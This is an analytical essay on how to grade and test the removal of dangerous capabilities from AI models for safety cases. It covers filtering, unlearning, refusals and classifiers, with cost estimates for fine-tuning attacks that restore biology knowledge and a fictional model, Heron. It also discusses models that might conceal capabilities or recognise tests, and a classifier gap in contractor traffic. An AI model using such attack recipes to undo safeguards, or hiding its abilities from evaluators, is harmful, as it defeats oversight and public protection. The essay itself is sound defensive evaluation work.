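Maiwald and colleagues convert computation into money by assuming the use of an H100, a widely used AI chip, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. They assume that fine-tuning achieves 34% of that speed and that the chip rents for $4 an hour. An exaFLOP (10¹⁸ operations) then costs about $3.30.

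If the developer used unlearning, the original model can serve as the untreated comparison. A developer who filtered the training data would have to train a second model on the unfiltered data, which is affordable for a small research model but rarely for a large commercial one.

### Choices that change the result

The cost depends heavily on the target score. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered protein model, matching the unfiltered model at predicting viral sequences cost $47 to $79. Matching it at ranking viral mutations took less computation, worth about $16 to $23 at the same prices. The first range is wide partly because they scored the fine-tuned model at only four checkpoints.

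Matching an untreated model is also a relative target, and the untreated model may be harmless or very dangerous. A fixed level of ability would be more informative for a safety case, because a highly capable filtered model might reach a dangerous level long before it matched the unfiltered version.

The cost also depends on the attacker's data. O'Brien and colleagues used papers that were close to ideal for an attacker and included the sources of the test questions, while their filtered models learned nothing about biological threats from Wikipedia articles. A real attacker's collection would probably fall in between, but gaps in it may not help the defender much. Maiwald and colleagues left all retroviruses out of the fine-tuning data, and the models recovered their performance on other viruses at about the same cost as before.

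Finally, the tester must choose a learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. A rate that is too low slows learning, and one that is too high can damage the model. *DETER* tried a range of learning rates on every model and reported the fastest recovery. At the next rate up or down, the models recovered more slowly or not at all. A tester who tried only one badly chosen rate could therefore wrongly conclude that a capability cannot be restored.

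### Training a model against a subject

*DETER*, published in November 2026, tests whether a developer can do better than leaving a subject out. Medicine again stands in for a dangerous subject. The researchers ranked the documents in a corpus of educational web pages by medical content and removed the highest-ranked until 20% of the text was gone. In a test, this removed 99% of medical documents, but more than half of what it removed was not medical.

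They then pretrained models of four sizes on the remaining text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. These extra steps added about 2% to the computation. This method, which the paper calls suppression, has little in common with training a finished model to refuse.

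Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here the ordinary training steps between the ascent steps protected the model's general abilities. At the largest size, its loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. On biology questions, its loss was 0.59 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 higher for filtering alone.

The researchers compared models trained with document filtering alone, models trained with token filtering, and document-filtered models to which they also applied RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activations. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted unseen PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took, averaged over three attacks.

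| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the smallest model, gradient ascent during pretraining tripled the effort needed to restore the capability compared with filtering alone. In the largest model, it increased that effort about twentyfold, even though the researchers used a weaker setting. RMU increased it by only about 50%.

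The timing of gradient ascent seems to be decisive. When the researchers applied it to the finished 521-million-weight model, using the same medical documents, the attack needed only 1.06 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone. The same kind of step during pretraining raised the number of tokens needed 13.5-fold.

The researchers do not know why. A worse score at the start is not enough to explain it, because the largest RMU model began with a loss on PubMed text 4.05 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.21 for filtering alone, and still recovered almost as quickly. Similarly, two versions of a 113-million-weight model that differed in how the training algorithm kept its running averages took about the same effort to restore, although one began with a loss 10.99 above the unfiltered model's and the other only 0.47 above it. An assessor therefore can't infer the effort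 needed from how badly a model does before the attack.

The twentyfold figure is approximate because the largest filtered model recovered in only two or three fine-tuning steps of 40,960 tokens each, while the model trained with gradient ascent took about 50. The researchers also pretrained each model only once, tested only one subject, and used no model much larger than a billion weights.

### Does the order hold?

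Some evidence supports this ranking. Rathi and Radford also counted how much medical text a model needed to match an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion weights, a model treated with RMU needed 1.5 times fewer tokens than one with document filtering, and 13 times fewer than one with token filtering and placeholders. In this experiment, the capability was harder to restore when the training data had been filtered than when RMU had tried to remove it afterwards. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer usually undo refusal training, which fits its place at the bottom of the ranking.

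But the same figures show that a treatment's category predicts rather little about the effort needed to restore a capability, and that how the developer carried out the treatment can matter more. Document filtering and token filtering both aim at absence, yet the effort differs almost ninefold between them, far more than between document filtering and RMU.

The *DETER* result is a bigger problem for the order, because it suggests that a developer can make a model harder to teach than one that simply lacks the knowledge. If assessors rank models by how much knowledge they contain, absence has to come first, since no model can contain less than none. But the effort needed to restore a capability has no such limit, so absence need not come first if assessors rank models by that effort.

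The right label for such a model is also unclear. Its ordinary training left out nearly all medical documents, which suggests absence, but the gradient ascent steps used some of them, so the model does not meet the strict standard for removal. The researchers leave open how much medical knowledge remains in it. An assessor who ranked it below a filtered model for that reason would have the order wrong, because its medical capability is harder to restore.

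Rosati and colleagues found another reversal in a very small language model. After they trained it on a task and then made it forget, the model needed about 250 steps to relearn the task, compared with about 75 for a model that had never learned it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the second model was also worse at the abilities both were supposed to keep.

The extra resistance was also fragile. Rewriting the weights of one of the forgetful models in a mathematically equivalent form cut its recovery from 280 steps to 25. The same kind of rewriting could even make the unfiltered large model from *Deep Ignorance*, which had trained on all the data, slower to reach a set score than the filtered one. *DETER* tested only attacks that used ordinary fine-tuning, so its twentyfold advantage might shrink against an attacker who rewrites the weights first.

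### What the attacks cost in computation and dollars

The next table converts the main results with the formula and prices given above.

| Attack | Tokens | Computation in exaFLOPs | Time on one H100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DETER*, 1.03 billion weights, filtering alone | 0.10 million | 0.0006 | 2 seconds | 0.2 cents |
| *DETER*, same size, filtering then RMU | 0.15 million | 0.0009 | 3 seconds | 0.3 cents |
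| *DETER*, same size, filtering with gradient ascent | 2.09 million | 0.013 | 38 seconds | 4 cents |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights, filtering | 305 million | 13 | 10 hours | $42 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion weights, filtering | 790 million to 1.3 billion | 14–24 | 12–20 hours | $47–79 |

A separate estimate agrees with the ten hours given for the attack by O'Brien and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues reported about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and Maiwald and colleagues take this to cover all four fine-tuning runs. If so, one run that changes all the weights takes close to 10 chip-hours and costs about $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

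A capability can remain very cheap to restore even after the cost rises twentyfold. Gradient ascent during pretraining raised the computing cost from a fifth of a cent to four cents, and loading the model onto the chip might take longer than the attack. Nobody has shown that the method works on a 6.9-billion-weight model, but even if it made the ten-hour attack 20 times longer, the attack would cost about $840, which many individuals could afford.

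The table does not rank the treatments, because the studies measured different things. *DETER* and O'Brien and colleagues both tested document filtering, but their attacks differ in computation by a factor of about 20,000. Most of that gap probably comes from the measurements. The *DETER* figure marks the point where a small model caught up at predicting medical papers, using the fastest learning rate the researchers could find. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 305 million tokens and did not report that the filtered models had caught up. The protein study differs too, because its tokens are amino acids.

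Even where an attack succeeds, its figure shows only what the capability costs *at most* to restore, because someone may find a cheaper way.

Even within one study, the choice of unit can reverse a trend. In *DETER*, restoring the largest filtered model took about a quarter fewer tokens than restoring the smallest, but seven times as much computation, because a larger model uses more computation per token. As a share of pretraining, the amount of training needed fell more than tenfold from the smallest model to the largest, because the larger models had also been pretrained on more text.

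The same applies to the models trained with gradient ascent. The largest needed five times as many tokens as the smallest, which the paper presents as growing resistance, but the amount needed fell from about 0.017% to 0.010% as a share of pretraining. An assessor who reads that a safeguard "gets stronger with scale" should ask which unit the developer used.

### Whether a matching score means a restored ability

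A model can match an untreated one on the chosen score and still lack the ability that matters. *DETER* checked for this by giving its models medical exam questions and similar tests when each one matched the untreated model on PubMed text. It measured the loss on the correct answers, which is lower when a model assigns them higher probability.

At 521 million weights, the gap between the filtered model's loss and the unfiltered model's rose slightly, from 1.37 before the attack to 1.54 after it. The gap for the model trained with gradient ascent fell from 5.33 to 2.32, which means that it still typically gave each token of a correct answer about a tenth of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. The attack probably taught both models more about the vocabulary and style of medical papers than about medicine.

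The figures in the table are therefore too low for an attacker who wants a model that can answer medical questions. The researchers continued the attack on their largest models to 16 million tokens, or about five minutes of computation. At that point, the model trained with gradient ascent still did worse on medical questions than the one with document filtering alone, but no worse than the one with token filtering. On PubMed text, it had needed nine times as many tokens to catch up as the token-filtered model. Its advantage over token filtering depended on the attacker's target and the length of the attack.

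The protein models recovered more completely. Maiwald and colleagues gave the restored model and the unfiltered one the same further training on laboratory measurements. Afterward, the two models' average rank correlations with the measured effects of mutations differed by at most 0.005. This result does not show what either model could contribute to a dangerous project, because no available test links such scores to biological risk.

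### Data and skill

Computation may be the smallest part of an attacker's costs. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker would not need the test questions included in that figure, but the researchers think good fine-tuning data could still cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. At that price, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the ten hours of computation. The documents used in the study were a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous ones, which may be harder to assemble.

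If data is scarce, a twentyfold increase in the tokens needed to restore a capability matters more than the added computation suggests. The papers used by O'Brien and colleagues averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers and 2.09 million is about 335. Finding 335 suitable documents on a restricted subject could be a serious obstacle, even if training on them takes less than a minute. It is hardly an obstacle for medicine and viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues did not include the cost of data in their estimate.

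The skill needed to restore a capability is harder to measure. Maiwald and colleagues note that some actors may not currently be able to fine-tune a language model. But an attacker has to acquire this skill only once, so a treatment that only makes the attack longer does little to stop anyone who already has it.

### Why the IAEA would not have used such a number for a category

The IAEA avoided quantitative criteria because the results depend on the analyst's assumptions. Measurements of the effort needed to restore a capability have the same weakness, because testers who choose different learning rates or target scores can get very different figures for the same model.

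Some other terms in the same 1991 document, such as "grace period", are closer to this measurement. To calculate a plant's grace period, an engineer first has to specify which accidents to consider and how much radiation may escape. The result applies only to that plant, its site and its licensing rules. Measuring the cost to restore a capability likewise requires a stated attack and a stated target, and the result applies only to the model tested.

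The IAEA treats "fault-tolerant" as a relative term, valid only for comparing two specific designs, and considers it meaningless to call a single design fault-tolerant. "Tamper-resistant" has the same problem. The largest *DETER* model is about 20 times as resistant as its filtered counterpart by one measure, but someone with a single modern chip could reach that measure's target in under a minute.

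A cooling system stays in its passive safety category until someone changes its design or the way it operates, but the estimated effort needed to restore a model's capability can fall without any change to the model if someone finds an easier attack.

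## Recording a grade for a whole AI system and using it in a safety case

People use the whole system, so an assessor who has examined a model's data filter, refusals and classifier separately still has to combine the results into one grade. The example below shows how to do this for Heron, an invented language model. All figures about it are fictional.

Heron has 8 billion weights. Its developer filtered virology papers out of the pretraining data and trained it on 2 trillion tokens. Tests showed that Heron had still learned some virology, so the developer applied an unlearning method to that knowledge and then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer first offered Heron as a hosted service, with a classifier that checked every request and reply, and published the weights six months later.

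### Heron's test results

The developer also trained an unfiltered model of the same size for comparison, which cost about $320,000 in computation. The assessor uses a private set of virology questions with four options each, so guessing yields 25%. The developer's experts judge that a model scoring below 40% gives no useful help. The assessor tests copies of Heron from before the refusal training, because refusals would hide which questions the model can answer.

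| Version tested | Score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered comparison model | 64% |
| Heron after filtering | 35% |
| Heron after filtering and unlearning | 28% |
| Unlearned Heron, fine-tuned on unrelated text | 34% |
| Unlearned Heron, with a relevant paper in the prompt | 57% |
| Unlearned Heron, fine-tuned on 400 million tokens of virology papers | 64% |

Fine-tuning on unrelated text brought back most of what the unlearning had hidden, so the assessor records it as suppressed, not removed. The successful attack in the last row took about 19 exaFLOPs, which is 0.02% of the computation used for pretraining and costs about $63.

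The assessor then tests the finished service with dangerous requests that include a pasted paper. Refusal training alone lets through 10% of them, the classifier alone 5%, and the two together 2%. If the two layers' errors were independent, the combined rate would be 0.5%, so the layers tend to miss the same requests. The 2% rate meets the developer's target of 3% or less.

### Which layers the grade should count

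Under the IAEA's rule, a system is only as passive as its least passive necessary component. For Heron, the hard part is deciding which layers are necessary, because users can seek help by different routes and each layer blocks only some of them.

If a user asks a question without supplying a source, the filter alone keeps Heron's score at 35%, below the 40% limit. The capability counts as absent on this route because the other layers are not needed. If the limit were 30%, the developer would also need the unlearning, and the grade would fall to suppressed.

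If the user pastes in a paper, the filter hardly helps. Only the refusals and the classifier together meet the 3% target, so the grade is suppressed.

An assessor can extend the IAEA's rule to layered safeguards by working route by route. A combination of layers is only as good as its weakest member. A route gets the grade of the best combination that meets the target, and the system gets the grade of its worst route:

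system grade = min over routes [ max over sufficient combinations ( min over layers in the combination ) ]

The grades, from best to worst, are absent, removed and suppressed. If any route has no combination that meets the target, the assessor writes "inability not established".

A sample argument by Clymer and colleagues has the same structure. They suggest that AI systems are probably safe if they cannot replicate themselves autonomously, or if their weights are secure and their actions on the server are well monitored. Either condition is enough for the argument, but the second holds only if both of its parts do.

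The extended rule does not penalise a developer for adding a classifier to a model that is already adequate without one. This gives developers a reason to call a necessary classifier an extra, so the assessor should switch it off and repeat the test. A service with five classifiers gets the same grade as a service with one, so the developer has to show the benefit of the other four in the measured failure rate.

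### The record for each release

| Field | Hosted service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Named capability | Useful help with making a virus more dangerous, with or without a source | Answering virology questions without a source |
| Equipment | Weights, classifier, accounts and servers | The file of weights |
| What the inability depends on | Without a source, the data filter; with one, refusal training and a running classifier | The data filter |
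| Conditions | No search tool, stored memory or customer fine-tuning; the classifier sees all traffic; the weights stay secret | Nobody supplies a source or trains the model further |
| Cost to restore | About 35 attempts for an even chance of one answer, if attempts are independent | At most $63 of computation, plus the cost of data and skill; tested with ordinary fine-tuning only |
| Direction of failure | In an outage, replies stop; after a missed request, the user gets the answer | The user gets the capability, and nobody can recall the copy |
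| Grade | Suppressed | Absent as released, for unaided answers only |

Publishing the weights removes the classifier, the account system, the secrecy of the weights and the developer's power to correct or withdraw the model. The refusals and the unlearning remain in the weights, but anyone can now train them away.

The capability named for the published weights is narrower because the assessor cannot grade the broader one. Without the classifier, the refusals let through 10% of requests that include a pasted paper, which misses the 3% target even before anyone tampers with the refusals. The entry for the broader capability would have to be "inability not established".

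### Events that void the grade

Each condition in the record can stop holding, and the assessor should list the events that would require new tests. For the hosted service, these include:

- **New fine-tuning, on any subject.** Unrelated text raised Heron's score from 28% to 34%. That is still below the limit, but a different set of text might do more.
- **A search tool or stored memory.** Even a question without a source then depends on the refusals and the classifier.
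- **A restored module.** If the developer trains a virology add-on for a vaccine laboratory, the service has the capability again, behind a switch.
- **A change in the classifier or in the traffic it covers.** This includes a new version, a new threshold or an exemption for some users.
- **A new version of the underlying model.** Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications run on another company's model, which may change without notice. A business that builds a product on Heron can rely on the grade only for the version that the assessor tested.

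After a newly published attack, the assessor only needs to update the cost to restore.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. An assessor who had tested only the public service would have missed this gap. Heron's developer could check for such gaps by sending a harmless test request through every access route each day, including those for staff and contractors, and confirming that the classifier flags it.

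Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and that regulators revoke certification when new evidence invalidates it. This works for a hosted service. Once Heron's weights are public, other people can fine-tune it or connect it to a search engine without telling the developer, and revoking certification does not remove their copies.

The assessor of an open-weight release must therefore treat foreseeable changes as normal conditions of use and test them before publication. The 10% training buffer in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues would be 200 billion tokens for Heron, or about $32,000 of computation, and the successful attack used one five-hundredth of that.

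### Which argument each grade supports

An inability argument has to hold even if the developer removes every restriction, so a developer cannot base one on suppressing a capability. The usual alternative is a control argument, in which the developer claims that the system cannot cause the harm while the restrictions are in place. Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a prerequisite for any control argument, so a developer who publishes the weights can no longer make one.

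Refusals fit neither type well. Clymer and colleagues place robustness to jailbreaks under trustworthiness, the claim that a system could cause harm but reliably behaves as intended. This claim is hard to support because users collectively may put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did.

| State of the capability | Argument it can support | What the developer must also show |
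|---|---|---|
| Absent, and costly to restore | Inability | The system fails the tests even after realistic retraining |
| Absent, but cheap to restore | Control | The weights stay secret, and users cannot supply what is missing |
| Removed after training | Inability if it withstands the same retraining, otherwise control | Relearning is no easier than for a filtered model |
| Suppressed by a classifier | Control | The weights stay secret, and the classifier covers all traffic |
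| Suppressed by refusals | Trustworthiness | The refusals withstand the jailbreaks that users will try |
| Concealed by the model | None | – |

The entry for removed capabilities gives unlearning more credit than the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, which lists it among examples of control arguments. Their classification suits most current unlearning methods, because brief retraining can reverse them. But if a capability is as hard to restore in an unlearned model as in one trained on filtered data, treating the two models differently would make the argument depend on how a model was trained instead of on what it can do.

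Heron's hosted service needs a control argument, supported by a trustworthiness argument for the refusals. Anthropic appears to reason similarly about biology. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that it has very strong biological safeguards because it saw concerning results in trials of how much its models help people. A developer with such results cannot argue from inability and has to show that the safeguards work.

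For the published weights, an inability argument depends on what the unfiltered comparison model could do, because an attacker can match that model for $63. If the unfiltered model is dangerous, the argument fails. If it could not meaningfully help anyone make a virus more dangerous, the argument may succeed, but the filter contributes little to it.

The developer could then argue by comparison, a method Lee and colleagues describe, and infer that Heron is acceptable because it is no worse than an existing baseline. If other open-weight models already answer virology questions better, an attacker has no reason to retrain Heron. That may be true, but the argument depends on other companies' models and would apply equally to an unfiltered Heron. It also gives every developer a reason to wait for someone else to filter first.

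### Whether a refusal is intrinsic

A developer might object that refusals are intrinsic to Heron because they are part of the weights and remain in the file after publication. The taxonomy of Lee and colleagues allows this view. They distinguish claims based on capabilities from claims based on constraints, but they expect the types to overlap. Their example of a claim, that a model "cannot perform X harmful capability", could describe a model that lacks the knowledge or, more loosely, one that always refuses. Clymer and colleagues would put these two models under different arguments.

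The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "intrinsic". The word can describe where a safeguard is, and refusal training is intrinsic in that sense. But the IAEA treats "intrinsic" as a synonym of "inherent", which it uses only when a hazard has been eliminated. Heron doesn't meet that standard, because it fails to refuse one in ten of the requests it should refuse.

In a safety case, it is safer to use "intrinsic" in the IAEA's sense. A reviewer who reads that Heron has an "intrinsic" protection could easily conclude that the model lacks the knowledge, and might then accept an inability argument that the evidence does not support. "Built into the weights" describes where the protection is without implying that the knowledge is absent.

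### An inability that nobody designed

The developer deliberately created Heron's inability, whereas in other safety cases the developer tests a model and finds it too weak to cause a particular harm. This difference matters for a recent assessment of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July. One of the risks it assesses is misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. The first of the eight claims in its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others concern how the models behave and how well safeguards would limit any damage.

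Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

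The review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The inability that the reviewers relied on seems to be found rather than designed. They attributed it to the models not yet being capable enough, rather than to a developer removing the skills needed to act covertly through filtering or unlearning. Removing those skills without damaging useful ones would also be hard, since a model that can plan a long software project has much of what it needs to plan a covert one.

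A found inability may not last, because the same company is trying to make its next model more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different risk, that AI systems greatly speed up AI research, but it shows how narrow the margin can be. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that its models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes.

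The last two limitations are especially serious for a found inability. Heron's developer can support its test scores with evidence about the data filter. But if failed tests are the only evidence of an inability, a model that concealed its ability would produce the same evidence.

A found inability can still be harder to reverse than a designed one. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2 unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Nobody filtered its training data to prevent one, but the model is weak in general, so a short course of fine-tuning on virology papers would not make it a capable scientific assistant. Heron, by contrast, is a capable model with one gap, which is much easier to fill.

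The record should therefore state the origin of the inability. For a found inability, the assessor should also list the model versions covered and the capability level at which the grade expires. Anthropic took a similar approach in 2025. According to METR, it argued that its assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope.

### Objections to a single letter

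Publishing Heron's weights made the dangerous capability much easier to get, yet the bottom row of its record appears to show an improvement, from "suppressed" for the hosted service to "absent" for the published weights. The grades differ because they cover different capabilities and do not measure resistance to attack. A reader who saw only a letter for each release would not know this and could reasonably conclude that publishing Heron had made it safer.

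The IAEA had a similar problem with the term "walkaway safe". Engineers never meant that a plant's staff could actually walk away after an accident, but others could understand it that way. The IAEA advised against the term and recommended stating how long the plant stays safe without human action. An assessor can likewise replace the letter with a short phrase, such as "suppressed on the hosted service, and dependent on a running classifier".

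A deeper objection is that safety is not a property of a model. Heron's weights are the same in both releases, but its developer needs a different argument for each. Buhl and colleagues stress that a safety case must concern outcomes, so a developer cannot complete one by showing that a design meets a standard. The outcome also depends on who uses the model, what else they can obtain, and what obstacles remain between a correct answer and a dangerous virus.

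This objection is correct, and it rules out using the grade as a verdict on safety. The grade is still useful because a reviewer needs to know which supports the safety case relies on. If the record contains the phrase "dependent on a running classifier", the reviewer can ask for traffic logs and an outage test. If the developer writes only that dangerous knowledge was "removed", the reviewer does not know what to check.

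The best argument for keeping some form of grade comes from the IAEA's reasons for defining its terms, though these support common definitions and give little support to letter grades. The IAEA recognised that many of its terms could mislead non-experts and considered leaving out the worst ones. It decided that people would use them anyway, and that careful descriptions might at least make the usage more accurate. AI developers already call capabilities "removed" or "unlearned" without a shared meaning. Lee and colleagues see the same problem in safety cases, where one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. Common definitions would expose these differences, but letter grades would hide them again.

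Definitions alone will not prevent false confidence, because the writers of a safety case may overlook a threat and its reviewers may not notice the gap. Clymer and colleagues cite an inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft, whose author proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on possible failures. They recommend reviewing both kinds of case, with independent experts writing the risk case. For Heron, those experts could start by looking for users whose traffic bypasses the classifier and by rescaling the published weights before fine-tuning them, since the $63 estimate covers only ordinary fine-tuning.
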